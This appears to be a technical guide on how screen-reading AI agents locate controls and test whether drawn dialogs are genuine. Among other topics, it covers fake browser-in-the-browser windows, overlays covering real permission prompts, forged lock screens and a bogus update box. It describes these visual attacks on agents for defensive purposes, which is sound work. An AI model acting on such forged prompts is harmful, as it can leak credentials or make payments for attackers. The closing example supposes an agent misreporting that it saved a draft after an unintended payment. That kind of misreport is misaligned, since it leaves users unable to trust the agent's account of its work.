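A genuine prompt can also mislead if something covers part of it. Chromium's developers consider this more dangerous than a complete fake. If an attacker covers the site's name in a real permission prompt with a different name, clicking "Allow" grants a real permission to the site whose name is hidden. The agent should check the prompt's whole rectangle for other windows, not just the button it means to click. A prompt's position doesn't show which page triggered it either. Chromium's *No Cross-Origin Full-Page Overlays* describes how a page hidden behind an overlay can still trigger prompts, which appear in front of the overlay and seem to belong to it.

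Cropping a screenshot to the opaque region removes the evidence at the region's edges. In a crop of the canvas, the second permission box would run from (40, 0) to (360, 116). It would be missing its top 24 rows and would look like a box that the page had painted against the canvas's top edge. An agent that receives only such crops can't use the edges, so its developer should supply the full screen and the region's rectangle.

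Browser automation tools can also capture the page alone, without the browser's own prompts or other programs' windows. An agent can compare this image with a full screenshot taken at nearly the same time. A box that appears in both images is part of the page, while one that appears only in the full screenshot probably came from the browser or another program. A page that changes quickly could also produce this difference.

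## Finding text and controls in the pixels

An agent that gets no structure from a canvas app, game or remote desktop has to find text and controls in a screenshot. Developers have built four kinds of tool for this, and agents still use all of them. On the painted payment form from the first section, the "Pay" button starts at (40, 248) and measures 96 by 36 pixels. Each tool would return something like this for it:

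| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template matching | A screenshot and a stored picture of the button | (40, 248), or nothing | The button has changed size or colour |
| Text recognition | A screenshot | "Pay" at 76, 258, 24, 16, plus all the other text | It misses icons and misreads small text |
| Screen parser | A screenshot | button "Pay" at 40, 248, 96, 36, plus the other controls it detects | It lists a picture of a button as a button |
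| Visual grounding model | A screenshot and the words "the Pay button" | (88, 266) | The point is on a similar control |

### Template matching

Template matching compares a small stored picture, the template, with every position in the screenshot and returns the position where the pixels differ least, if the difference is small enough. *HIDAgent* (Bigham, 2026) names Prefab (2010) and Sikuli as early systems that read interfaces with stored templates. Bigham's toolkit, which operates a phone or computer from a separate machine, still has a function that takes a picture of a control and returns its location. This function suits controls whose appearance the developer knows in advance, such as the AssistiveTouch menu on an iPhone.

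Template matching fails when the control looks different from the saved template. An icon 24 pixels wide grows to 30 pixels when the user sets the display scale to 125%, so a matcher that works at only one size no longer finds it. A dark theme or a highlight under the mouse pointer can also prevent a match. If ten files each have an identical bin icon, the template matches all ten. Someone also has to save each template beforehand, so the method doesn't work on an unfamiliar app.

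### Text recognition

Text recognition, or OCR, turns a screenshot into lines of text, each with a rectangle marking its position. In Tactile, the tool layer from the first section, Liu and colleagues also store the centre of each line so the agent can click it. They write that OCR can fail on low-contrast text, icons without words, animations, overlapping windows, unusual fonts and unsupported languages.

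A single wrong character in an amount or an account number can be a serious error. If the software misses a decimal point, 120.00 becomes 12000. An agent can enlarge that part of the screenshot and read the number again, or copy it as text if the program allows it.

OCR also returns words without roles or states, so a search for "Pay" on the payment form finds both the heading "Pay an invoice" and the button.

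### Screen parsers

A screen parser rebuilds a list of controls from a screenshot. An element detector, a model trained on labelled screenshots, finds the rectangles that look like buttons, text fields or icons. The parser then usually adds text from OCR, and some parsers also describe each icon in words.

Bigham describes Apple's Screen Recognition as one of the first comprehensive systems for identifying every element in a screenshot. Apple released it in iOS 14 as part of the VoiceOver screen reader. OmniParser (2024) produces a similar list of elements for agents, and HIDAgent uses OmniParser to get each element's type, position and content. Screen2AX (2025) generates macOS accessibility data from a screenshot.

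For the painted form, a parser might return this invented list:

```
{"type": "text field", "content": "120.00", "box": [40, 96, 280, 32]}
{"type": "checkbox", "content": "Save this payee", "box": [40, 144, 150, 20]}
{"type": "text field", "content": "", "box": [48, 192, 280, 32]}
{"type": "button", "content": "Pay", "box": [40, 248, 96, 36]}
```

The list looks much like the accessibility tree of the ordinary form, but every role in it is a guess. It also doesn't show that "Pay" is disabled or who supplied the card field.

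Parsers can also miss controls, merge neighbouring ones or list controls that appear only in a video.

### Visual grounding models

A visual grounding model takes a screenshot and a description of the target and returns a point to click. In many agents, the main model can do this without a separate parser. Instead of a point, *Seg2Click* (2026) predicts a mask of all the pixels where the requested click would work.

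Some models give screen positions on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000 in each direction, whatever the size of the screen. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady, 2026) converts these positions back to pixels. On a screen 5,120 pixels wide, neighbouring grid positions are about 5 pixels apart, which is precise enough for most buttons but not for placing a point in a technical drawing.

Training data for these models can come from artificial webpages. *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating pages in a browser, which gives the exact position of every control, and testing nine points on each target to make sure it is visible. The data also includes instructions for which no correct target exists. Without such training, a model may return a point for any description. If a user asks for "Save" and the form has only "Pay", clicking "Pay" is much worse than reporting that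 "Save" is missing.

Grounding models often choose a plausible point on the wrong control. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials science software, describes an agent running on Doubao-seed-1-8 that had to compare two spectra in a program with several toolbars of similar icons. By step 40, its repeated wrong clicks had opened 19 data grids, and it had still not selected both spectra. About 30% of the inspected runs with this model contained at least one grounding error, and the agent recovered in half of those.

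Access to structure reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. In *Are We There Yet?*, GPT-5 received both a screenshot and the interface tree. It still made grounding errors, including made-up control names and coordinates that missed the intended element, in 24.6% of the commands it failed to complete.

### Combining the methods

Tactile uses accessibility data first. It uses OCR when a control lacks a useful name or its visible text is more useful, and uses only the image for canvases, remote desktops and icons without words. It lists each possible target with its position, the actions it supports and a label for its source.

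If an accessible button has no name and OCR finds "Send" inside its rectangle, Tactile can merge the two into one candidate, which the agent can press through the accessibility interface. When the text is inside an opaque canvas, it remains a separate candidate that the agent can click only by coordinates. In the video editor CapCut, for example, accessibility data covered the menus, dialogs and export controls, but the timeline and preview required vision.

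Tactile shortens the list of candidates before passing it to the model, which might remove a control that becomes relevant later. It saves the full list separately, so a developer can check whether a missing control was never detected or was ranked too low.

HIDAgent controls a device entirely from the outside. It captures the screen through an HDMI cable, and a small circuit board acts as a keyboard and mouse. The parts cost less than $30, and the controlled device needs no extra software, which helps when its owner can't install any. But the agent gets only the screen image, with no data about the interface's structure. In Bigham's informal tests, Claude and Google's open model Gemma both struggled on large desktop screens, and shrinking the screenshots to below 1,000 pixels in each direction didn't help. These tests predate the strongest models of 2026.

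Playwright's vision mode lets an agent switch between element references and screenshot coordinates. Playwright recommends it for canvases, maps, image editors and points on a chart.

### Converting coordinates

A correct point is useless if the agent clicks it in the wrong coordinate system. Suppose a remote desktop's guest has a screen of 2560 by 1440 pixels, and the client shows it at 1280 by 720, starting at (100, 80) on the local screen. The agent wants to click a control at (1900, 1000) on the guest:

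```
local x = 100 + 1900 × (1280 / 2560) = 1050
local y =  80 + 1000 × (720 / 1440)  = 580
```

To convert a local point back, the agent subtracts the offset and multiplies by two. This also doubles any error, so a click that is 6 pixels off on the local screen is 12 pixels off on the guest. A click aimed at the centre of a control 16 guest pixels wide misses if it lands more than 8 guest pixels to either side.

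Black bars can also shift the picture. If the client's display area were 1280 by 800 pixels, the client might centre the picture and leave a 40-pixel bar above and below it. The same control would then be at (1050, 620), and an agent that ignored the bar would click 80 guest pixels too high. HIDAgent removes black borders before it looks for controls, though a program with a black background could make the true edge hard to find.

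Zooming adds another conversion. Suppose the agent crops the local screen from (850, 480) to (1250, 680) and enlarges the crop by a factor of three. The model finds the control at (600, 300) in the enlarged picture. Dividing by three and adding the coordinates of the crop's top-left corner gives (1050, 580) again. A 6-pixel error in the enlarged picture is only 2 pixels on the local screen and 4 on the guest.

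Tactile avoids some of these mistakes by converting all positions to macOS screen points before the agent sees them.

HIDAgent also has to work out where the pointer is, because an ordinary mouse reports only how far it has moved. The toolkit first pushes the pointer into the top left corner. It then moves the pointer to two positions a known distance apart, takes a screenshot at each and measures how far the pointer moved in the screenshots. Operating systems often move the pointer further when the mouse moves quickly, so HIDAgent breaks long movements into steps of 10 units.

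### Scaling and compression

Enlarging a crop does not restore detail that the client discarded when it shrank the picture. In the example above, an icon 16 pixels wide on the guest is only 8 pixels wide on the local screen. Two icons that differ by a thin line may look identical at that size. If the client can show the guest at full size, the agent should use that setting and scroll, even though it then sees less of the desktop at once.

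Remote desktops and video calls also often compress the picture by discarding fine detail. Small text and thin coloured lines degrade most, because many video formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Some remote desktop programs send a rough picture first and sharpen it when the screen stops changing. An agent that can't read a number should wait a moment and take another screenshot before guessing.

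HDMI capture has similar drawbacks. Bigham notes that the captured picture has a lower resolution than the original screen and often includes the mouse pointer, which could cover part of a word. A screenshot taken on the device itself is sharper, but the file stays on the device.

### Grounding results on professional software

ScreenSpot-Pro is the most widely reported grounding benchmark for dense professional software. Each task has a screenshot and a short instruction, and a click counts as correct if it falls inside the target's rectangle. According to *GUI-Libra* (2026), the screenshots measure up to 5120 by 2880 pixels, while most in the easier ScreenSpot-V2 are below 2560 by 1440.

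Models have nearly solved the easier benchmark. In July, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) reported 97.5% for a model with 27 billion parameters. In August, *GUI-Lens* (2026), which zooms in through successive crops, reached 96.8% with GPT-5.5.

The scores on ScreenSpot-Pro vary more. The highest score below comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September. One of the lower scores comes from *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), which introduces SPARK, a method for choosing which parts of the screen a model should examine more closely.

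| System | Setup | Date in 2026 | ScreenSpot-Pro | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | No tools, best score at any effort level | September | 92.7% | OpenAI |
| GUI-Lens with GPT-5.5 | Successive crops | August | 87.9% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
| Claude Fable 5 | No tools | September | 87.3% | OpenAI |
| GroundCascade | Two Indeed-UI models, up to five calls | November | 85.33% | Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady |
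| GPT-5.6 Sol | No tools, best score at any effort level | September | 76.9% | OpenAI |
| Qwen-UI-Agent, 27B | No zoom | July | 76.6% | *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* |
| Qwen3-VL with SPARK | Adaptive zoom | November | 68.7% | *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* |
| Seg2Click-9B | Predicts a mask | October | 55.22% | *Seg2Click* |

GroundCascade ranked first on the benchmark's official leaderboard in November, but the leaderboard did not include GPT-6 Astra's score. Even at that score, a model misses about one click in 14, and a task in professional software may require dozens.

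How a model is shown the screen can matter as much as which model is used. Indeed-UI-32B, one of the models in GroundCascade, scored 73.69% from a single view of the whole screen. Adding a second view, cropped around its first answer, raised this to 82.67%. Across 1,581 tasks, the second view corrected 184 wrong answers but made 42 right ones wrong. A crop makes a small icon easier to see, but it can cut off the panel title that distinguishes the icon from a similar one elsewhere.

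GroundCascade therefore compares the two answers. If they differ by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height, it accepts the second. Otherwise, it calls another model and sometimes checks one more crop, chosen to contain all the earlier answers. It averages 2.56 calls per task.

When the two answers agreed this closely, 9.8% were still wrong. When they did not, 40.3% of the first model's zoomed answers were wrong. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding when to look again, but it isn't a sufficient check before a payment. In 113 of the 117 cases where the model was wrong despite agreement between its two answers, both had missed the target.

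Icons remain harder than text for many models. In the benchmark's CAD (computer-aided design) programs, Qwen3-VL found 14.1% of icons on its own and 40.6% with SPARK. In office software, SPARK raised the rate from 35.8% to 67.9%. Using a model with 9 billion parameters instead of 0.8 billion also raised Seg2Click's accuracy, by 16.72 percentage points on icons and 10.94 points overall.

UI-Vision, another benchmark of desktop software, includes instructions that identify a control by its position relative to others. Qwen3.6-27B scored 60.41% on these from a single view, compared with 71.16% on basic instructions. GroundCascade scored 72.20% overall on UI-Vision in November.

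The same model can also score quite differently on the same benchmark. Phoulady and Ahmady Phoulady measured 66.02% for Qwen3.6-27B on UI-Vision with their own prompt and 58.65% with the coordinate format released for UI-Venus-2. Other conditions also differed, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, a difference of a few points between two published systems is weak evidence of which model is better.

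Some scores also don't measure whether a model can tell that a target is missing. In OSWorld-G-Refined, 54 of the 564 tasks have a target that isn't on the screen, and GroundCascade's score of 88.43% covers only the other 510. An agent working in an unfamiliar canvas app needs to locate targets and also recognize when they are absent.

### Drawing on a canvas

Drawing often requires more precision than clicking a button, where any point inside the button works. *PAGER* (Wei, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on geometric constructions in GeoGebra, a mathematics program with a drawing canvas. An agent had to place points, lines and circles within a few pixels of the right position. A misplaced point also shifts every line and circle built from it.

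In these tests, published in May, general models could choose the right type of action more than 88% of the time and still complete fewer than 6% of the tasks. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all since replaced by newer ones. A construction took about 46 actions on average. If each action independently had a 95% chance of being right, all 46 would be right only about 9% of the time.

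Wei and colleagues trained a model for this work, and it completed 4.1 times as many tasks as the best general model. It plans the construction so that each object comes after the ones it depends on, then uses the visible range of the axes to convert each step into pixel positions. For example, if a canvas 1,000 pixels wide shows x from -5 to 5, then x = 2 is 700 pixels from its left edge. An agent that can read the axes can calculate positions this way instead of estimating them from the picture.

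Many design programs support macros or a programming interface, which give an agent more exact control than the mouse. *CADWorld* (2026), a benchmark of long design tasks, compares four such programs, FreeCAD, Fusion 360, SolidWorks and Siemens NX. An agent with permission to use macros or the programming interface can specify a 40 mm line instead of dragging until the line looks right.

### Hidden states

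Some facts are not in the pixels, so a better grounding model would not find them. *CanvasObs* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tldraw, a whiteboard app with an unlimited canvas. In one task, the agent had to move a blue chart from under a stack of other charts. In another, it had to move a finding connected to a piece of evidence. Two arrows appeared to make the connection, but the app recorded only one as attached.

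Given a screenshot and a summary of the shapes in the relevant area, the agent moved the right objects in 16.5% of trials. When Xu and colleagues added details from the app's own records, such as colours, layers and arrow attachments, the rate rose to 48.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 29.5% to 94.5%, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini gained less. All three models ran with optional reasoning turned off. Xu and colleagues chose situations where the picture was ambiguous, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work.

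Even with the extra details, when the agent chose the right objects, it put them in an acceptable place in only 52.8% of those trials.

Ordinary programs hide information too. In *Are We There Yet?*, 21.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful commands involved a control that the agent could reach only through another menu or dialog. For example, GPT-5 could set narrow margins in Word but failed to set custom ones, which required opening a dialog. An agent that doesn't find a control in the screenshot should look through the likely menus before it reports that the program lacks the feature.

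### Inferred controls and provenance

All four methods detect that something looks like a button or a password box, but they provide no evidence of which program, website or machine drew it. An agent's tools therefore must not present the result as if it came from the operating system.

Many detectors attach a confidence score to each element. A score of 0.98 for a password box means the pixels closely resemble the password boxes in the detector's training data. An exact copy of a Windows password prompt gets the same score as the original. A clean forgery may score higher than a genuine prompt that compression has blurred.

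Agreement between methods doesn't show who drew a control, because they all use the same pixels. If OCR, a parser and a grounding model all find a "Pay" button in the same place, the agent has good reason to believe that its coordinates are right, but it has learned nothing about who drew the button.

The distinction is easy to miss when a tool formats its guesses as an accessibility tree. One of Bigham's prototypes, Screen Reader Anywhere, uses OmniParser to turn another device's screen into a webpage that a blind person can use with their own screen reader. The browser builds a real accessibility tree for this page, with real buttons and text fields. But the browser records the page's origin as the prototype's web server, not the program that drew the original controls. If the device displays a forged password prompt, the new page may contain a well-formed password field.

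Tactile's source labels prevent part of this confusion by letting an agent distinguish candidates found by OCR from those in the accessibility tree and treat them differently. Liu and colleagues call this record "provenance", but it only records how Tactile found a control and doesn't identify who drew it.

A tool can keep inferred facts separate from recorded ones by giving them different fields. For the password prompt in the remote desktop from the previous section, an entry might look like this:

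```
{"looks_like": "password box",
 "nearby_text": "Windows Security",
 "box": [560, 520, 300, 32],
 "found_by": "screen parser",
 "window_owner": "RDP client",
 "owner_reported_by": "local operating system"}
```

The agent can then apply the ownership rule to the recorded owner. The tool has to keep all recognised text inside the `nearby_text` field, because an attacker can display the words "reported by local operating system" on the screen.

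## Testing whether a drawn dialog or button is genuine

*From Assistants to Adversaries* (2025), a study of agents on phones, warns that agents relying only on image recognition may fail to distinguish forged interface elements from real ones. Such an agent can test a suspicious dialog by dragging it or pressing a key and watching how the picture changes, or by looking for the same request somewhere else. These tests can add evidence that a single image lacks. They work only if a genuine element responds in a way that whoever drew that part of the screen can't copy, and most of the obvious tests don't meet this condition.

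### Tests that provoke a response

Either the model or its harness, the software that carries out the model's actions, can run these tests.

| Test | What a genuine element does | What an imitation has to do | Can the region's owner imitate it? | What the test may trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drag the dialog past the region's edge | A dialog with its own window crosses the edge | Appear outside the region | Only by opening a real window | Pressing the mouse on a painted title bar counts as a click |
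| Move or resize the window behind it | A separate window usually stays where it is | Shift its picture the opposite way | Partly, since a page can read its window's position but can't draw outside it | The page may rearrange itself, so later clicks miss |
| Watch the pointer's shape | A text field usually shows a text cursor, and many buttons leave the arrow unchanged | Change the pointer | Yes | Hovering may open a menu |
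| Press Tab and watch the keyboard focus | One outline or text cursor moves between controls | Draw a moving outline | Yes | Space or Enter would then press whatever has focus |
| Press Ctrl+Alt+Del | Windows shows its own security screen | Receive the keys first | No for a page or ordinary program, yes for a hostile guest | A Linux machine may restart |
| Leave full screen | A system prompt stays and the browser's controls return | Draw a fake browser window | Partly, until the page really leaves full screen | The page may enter full screen again |
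| Reach the same setting by a known path | The same request or setting appears there | Control that path too | Only if the path runs through the region | Opening the setting may start a download |

ThaiCERT's *Hackers Use Browser-in-the-Browser (BitB) Technique to Create Fake Login Windows* recommends testing a pop-up login window by dragging it. A fake one is part of the page, so it can't leave the browser window. The agent has to drag it all the way to the edge, because a fake can also move within the page. Tom's Guide's *This 'browser in browser' attack will steal your passwords* describes one, by a hacker known as mr.d0x, that the user can grab by its title bar and move around.

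A dialog that crosses the browser window's edge has a real window, but it may still be fake because any program or website can open one. This test was even less useful with older browsers. CERT/CC, a US centre that handles reports of software flaws, documented that Internet Explorer let pages create frameless pop-ups anywhere on the screen, on top of all other windows. A dialog that stays inside the edge can also be genuine, because browsers attach some of their own prompts to their window.

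In a remote desktop, the agent has to drag the dialog past the edge of the browser or program window inside the guest, because moving the client's window on the local screen moves the guest's whole picture, including genuine and forged dialogs.

Pointer shape and keyboard focus are the weakest tests. They can expose a button that is only part of a video, because it doesn't react, but a page can easily imitate both. *vWitness* (Shuang, Zhao and Lie, 2023), a system for checking what a web form displays, uses consistency rules that an agent could borrow. The screen should show at most one text cursor, one focus outline and one text highlight, all in the same field, and the text cursor and highlight should never appear together. A fake password box breaks the first rule if its text cursor blinks while another is still blinking in the document behind it, though a careful attacker would avoid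 this. The agent should never type a real password to see whether a box accepts it.

### Ctrl+Alt+Del and full screen

A secure attention sequence is a key combination, such as Ctrl+Alt+Del on Windows, that the operating system handles before any ordinary program receives it. Suppose a guest appears to show the Windows lock screen and asks for a password. The agent presses Ctrl+Alt+End, which Microsoft's RDP client passes to the guest as Ctrl+Alt+Del. If the session is locked, Windows shows its sign-in screen. If a menu with "Lock" and "Sign out" appears instead, the session wasn't locked and something inside it drew the lock screen.

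The agent should take the key combination from its own settings, not from the screen. *PROTECTION* (Dhar, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who displays instructions for a false sequence and then asks for secret information. Windows ignores ordinary simulated presses of Ctrl+Alt+Del, so an agent usually can't run this test by typing through software on the local machine, but it can use a device that acts as a physical keyboard.

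Leaving full screen can take several attempts. text/plain's *attack techniques fullscreen abuse* (2023) describes scam pages that re-enter full screen at the next click or keystroke. Trying to close the tab then opens a genuine browser dialog, where the user has to choose "Leave". Some of these pages also load code that triggers a notification from the computer's real security software. Verifying that notification would still give an agent no evidence about the warning drawn next to it.

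### Going around the prompt

The most useful test is to reach the setting or login page by a known path, because the agent may then no longer need to know who drew the prompt. If a box on a map asks for the user's location, the agent can check the site's access in the browser's own settings, where the page can't change what is displayed. If a login window appears, the agent can open a new tab and go to the address it already has for the service.

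An agent checking whether a dialog is genuine needs to confirm it somewhere outside the region it suspects. A game draws both its warnings and its settings menu, so a match between them shows only that the game is consistent. An attacker who fully controls a virtual machine can also forge its system settings. Some genuine requests, such as a one-time question about whether to overwrite a file, can't be checked this way because they appear nowhere else.

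### Comparison with stored pictures

A developer could give an agent pictures of genuine dialogs to compare with what it sees. *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes phishing detectors that compare a suspicious webpage with stored pages from commonly imitated brands. If a page looks like a bank's login page but has a different address, the detector reports it. A dialog inside an opaque region has no address to check, so a good copy would match the pictures as well as a genuine dialog would.

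A mismatch is also weak evidence, because genuine dialogs change with updates, themes, languages and display scales. Even without such changes, two computers can draw the same page differently. Shuang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to differences in browsers, graphics drivers, fonts and text smoothing, and warn that pixel-by-pixel comparison would cause many false alarms. For text, their system uses a neural network to tell these differences from tampering. The training data included 278,256 images of single characters in 231 fonts.

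Looser comparisons can instead miss changes that matter. An image hash is a short fingerprint that stays similar when a picture changes slightly. According to *Using Context and Interactions to Verify User-Intended Network Requests* (Shuang, Wong and Lie, 2020), which describes an earlier version of the same system, image hashes aren't sensitive enough to detect a single changed character. On an invoice, that character could be a digit in the account number.

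Attackers can also avoid a match on purpose. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation* describes phishing pages with a slight blur or colour shift that people don't notice but that defeats automated comparison with known login pages. Some phishing kits also vary the layout, background and logos. An agent that looks for suspicious copies would miss these pages. Trusting any page that matches a stored picture would also be unsafe, because the agent would accept an exact copy.

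The agent's own earlier screenshot is a more limited reference. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* compares the area around a planned click with the same area in that screenshot. This can reveal changes made since the screenshot, but not a forgery that was already in it.

### Secret images

*Trusted Paths for Browsers* explains that a secure connection protects people only if a hostile server can't imitate the signals the browser uses to show that the connection is secure. Banks tried to give customers a signal that was hard to imitate by using a secret image. The customer chose a picture when registering, and the bank showed it above the password box at every login. If the picture was missing or wrong, the customer was supposed to stop.

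Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to do tasks on its website and removed the usual picture from one of the logins. Of the 25 participants who reached this step with their own accounts, 23 entered their passwords anyway. So did all 35 who were playing a role with test accounts, including 17 whose instructions stressed security. The participants were mostly students, and three people had declined to take part because of privacy concerns, so the sample may have been less cautious than bank customers in general.

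Lee and Bauer, in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, tested a larger and more varied group. The 482 participants, recruited online, logged in to an imitation bank, most of them over at least five days. At the last login, an "under maintenance" notice replaced the security image, and 73% of participants entered their passwords anyway.

Lee and Bauer contrast this with an earlier study by Herzberg and Margulies, in which about 60% of users detected fake login pages. Those users were computer science students who had to click their picture before they could log in and could earn bonus marks for spotting attacks. The researchers excluded the 26% who didn't try. In Lee and Bauer's study, a required click did not necessarily help, and neither higher pay nor reminders about security had an effect, so the gap between the studies remains hard to explain.

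These results matter less for agents, because a harness can check for the picture at every login and stop if it is missing. Copying is the larger problem. Consumerist's *Banks Ditching Online Security Images Some Experts Call “Worse Than Useless”* (2015) reported that fraudsters had learned to copy the picture from a screen and show it on a fake site. A phishing service that relays the login in real time can also get the picture from the bank and pass on any security question.

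A picture that changes with each session is harder to reuse. Schneier on Security's *Security Skins* describes a scheme in which the browser and the server independently calculate the same image, and the user checks that the two match. A program could compare the images more reliably than a person, but it would need to get the browser's image through a channel that the page can't write to. A browser that offered agents such a channel could send them the page's address instead.

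### Watermarks in Azure Virtual Desktop

Azure Virtual Desktop, Microsoft's service for renting remote Windows desktops, can display faint QR codes across the picture. According to Microsoft's *Watermarking in Azure Virtual Desktop*, each code contains the connection's ID or, if the administrator prefers, the device's ID. An administrator can look up a connection ID in the service's logs to find the session. Microsoft presents the codes as a deterrent that helps companies trace leaked screenshots, and doesn't propose using them to check dialogs.

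The codes would be little use for telling a genuine dialog from a forged one, because they appear over both. An agent could read a code and ask an administrator whether its connection ID belongs to the machine the agent was supposed to use. But the ID identifies the whole session, so anyone who obtains a screenshot can copy a still-valid code into a fake desktop.

The codes may also be absent for ordinary reasons. The service doesn't apply them to RemoteApp programs or to direct connections made with the standard Windows client. According to the policy text in *Enable Watermarking for Secure Windows 365 and AVD Experience*, the host instructs the client to project the code, so a screenshot taken inside the guest, before the picture reaches the client, probably wouldn't include it.

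### Systems that certify what a screen displays

Researchers have built systems that check a whole web form against a description from the server. These systems are designed for a person using a computer that malware may control.

*IntegriScreen* (Sluganovic, Ulqinaku and colleagues, 2020) uses a phone's camera to check a form on the computer's screen. The server sends the phone a list of every label and field, with its position and starting value. The phone checks the screen against this list, reads what the person enters, and sends those values to the server over its own connection. The server accepts the form only if the phone's values match the computer's. Only the highlighted field may change while the person types. Otherwise, malware could alter the account number while the person was typing the amount. The system detected over 98% of the attacks in its tests.

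ProtectIOn, a system by Dhar and colleagues, puts a small device between the computer and the monitor. The server signs a description of the form, and the page displays the description as a QR code. The device reads the code from the video signal, checks the signature, draws the form itself and dims the rest of the screen. It also signs whatever the person types. Malware can copy the form and the dimming, but the server rejects any input without the device's signature. This protects a payment, but a password typed into the copy still goes straight to the malware, so the person has to press the secure attention sequence before entering secret information.

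Dhar and colleagues reject a simpler design in which the device signs a screenshot when the person clicks "Submit". Their objection is that malware could display a misleading form and switch to the correct one just before the device takes the screenshot.

vWitness reduces this problem by checking the screen at random times. It runs underneath the operating system, where malware in Windows or the browser can't alter it, and compares each captured picture with the server's description. If the form and the person's entries pass, it signs the request. It was 99.97% accurate at validating pages and interactions.

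vWitness waits a random 0 to 500 milliseconds between captures. If every delay in that range is equally likely, a false picture shown for t milliseconds at a random moment is missed with probability (1 − t/500)². A picture shown for 50 milliseconds is missed 81% of the time, and one shown for 500 is always caught. The researchers accept this because people may not perceive an image shown for less than half a second. An agent can read an image from a single screenshot, so malware that knew when the agent would take one could show a false picture just long enough to appear in it.

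vWitness would also reject an agent that generates its clicks in software, because it treats activity from a physical keyboard or mouse as evidence that a person is present. It doesn't support videos or third-party adverts, whose appearance the server can't describe in advance. More importantly, all of these systems assure a server that it received what the person meant to send, whereas an agent facing an unexpected dialog needs assurance that the dialog is genuine.

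### What a signed dialog would have to cover

Signed dialogs could give an agent that assurance. Suppose software makers attached a signature to each dialog, perhaps as a QR code so that a screenshot-only agent could read it. How much it proved would depend on what it covered:

| What the signature covers | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|
| The maker's name | Copy the code onto any other dialog |
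| The name, text and buttons | Replay an old dialog that was once genuine |
| All of that and a random number the agent has just chosen | Relay the number to a real copy of the program on another machine |
| All of that and the machine and session | Put misleading content around the dialog, or cover part of it |
| All of that, the dialog's position and everything around it | Change the picture after the check |

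The fourth row shows a known attack on earlier systems that protect only part of the screen. Shuang, Wong and Lie call it context hiding. In their example, malware hides everything on a page except a genuine protected payment form and surrounds the form with an appeal for donations. The form passes every check of the form alone, but the money goes to the attacker.

An ordinary program can't sign the last row, because it doesn't know what other programs have drawn around its window. Only software that assembles or captures the final picture, such as the operating system or a component underneath it, could sign it. If an attacker controlled that software, the signature would be worthless. The harness should verify the signature itself and keep the result separate from the dialog's text.

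There seems to be no published proposal from 2025 or 2026 for signing interface elements for agents, and so no test of one. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) identifies a gap that signing would fill, which is that screenshots, page structure, files and tool output all reach the agent's model together, with no record of where each came from.

### An "update required" box in a remote accounting program

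Suppose an agent is entering invoices in an accounting program on a Windows guest, through an ordinary RDP picture with no relay. A box appears with the text "Update required. Install version 15 to continue" and the buttons "Update now" and "Later". The ownership rule implies that the box comes from the guest, not the local computer.

If an agent has a stored picture of a program's update dialog, and the dialog on screen differs only in the colour of one button, the difference could come from a redesign or an imperfect fake.

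The agent then drags the box by its title bar. The box moves past the edge of the accounting program's window and over the guest's desktop, so it has its own window and isn't an advert or webpage painted inside the program. The pointer stays an arrow over both buttons, and pressing Tab moves an outline from one to the other, but this would happen in almost any dialog, real or forged.

Next, the agent presses Ctrl+Alt+End to bring up the guest's security screen and opens Task Manager from there. Task Manager lists the box under a program named after the accounting software's updater. This is slight evidence that the box is genuine, but malware could use the same name.

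Finally, the agent checks whether there is an update to install. The accounting program's Help menu shows version 14.2. On the local computer, the agent opens the software maker's website at the address the user's company already has on file, and the site lists 14.2 as the current version. The update described in the box doesn't exist, so the agent presses neither button and reports the box to the user and the guest's administrator.

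If the website had listed version 15, the box's text would have been accurate, but the agent still wouldn't know what "Update now" installs. It should then leave the box alone and ask the administrator to install the update from the maker's website.

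## Acting on a picture that may have changed: remote desktops, video and games

An agent usually acts several seconds after it takes a screenshot. If a dialog opens or a list moves in the meantime, the agent's click can land on the wrong control. Inside an opaque region, the agent has no element references, so it has to click by coordinates, and nothing in the tree changes when those coordinates go out of date.

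### The gap between screenshot and click

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* measured the time between capturing the screen over VNC and sending the input. Across ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model released in September, had a similar delay in the game tests in *AutoPILOT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), with a median of 6.1 seconds per call at low reasoning effort.

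A remote session adds network delay in both directions. Here is an invented but plausible timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.00 s | The guest draws an invoice form |
| 0.08 s | The picture reaches the client, and the agent takes a screenshot |
| 0.30 s | The screenshot reaches the model |
| 5.30 s | The model's answer arrives: click (625, 385) |
| 5.35 s | The harness sends the click |
| 5.41 s | The click reaches the guest |

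*The World Won't Wait* (2026), which tests agents in games that keep running, distinguishes response latency from action age. Response latency is the time from the observation to the model's answer, here 5.22 seconds. Action age is the time from the observation until the action takes effect, here 5.33 seconds, or 5.41 counting from when the guest drew the picture. The outcome depends on what is on the guest's screen when the action takes effect.

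Suppose the agent meant to click "Save draft" at (625, 385). At 3 seconds, a scheduled payment run in the accounting program opens the "Confirm payment" dialog, and its "Pay" button covers that point. The click pays 120.00 to Harbour Supplies, and the agent would probably report that it had saved the draft. Typing is just as risky, because the new dialog usually takes the keyboard focus and Enter may press its default button.

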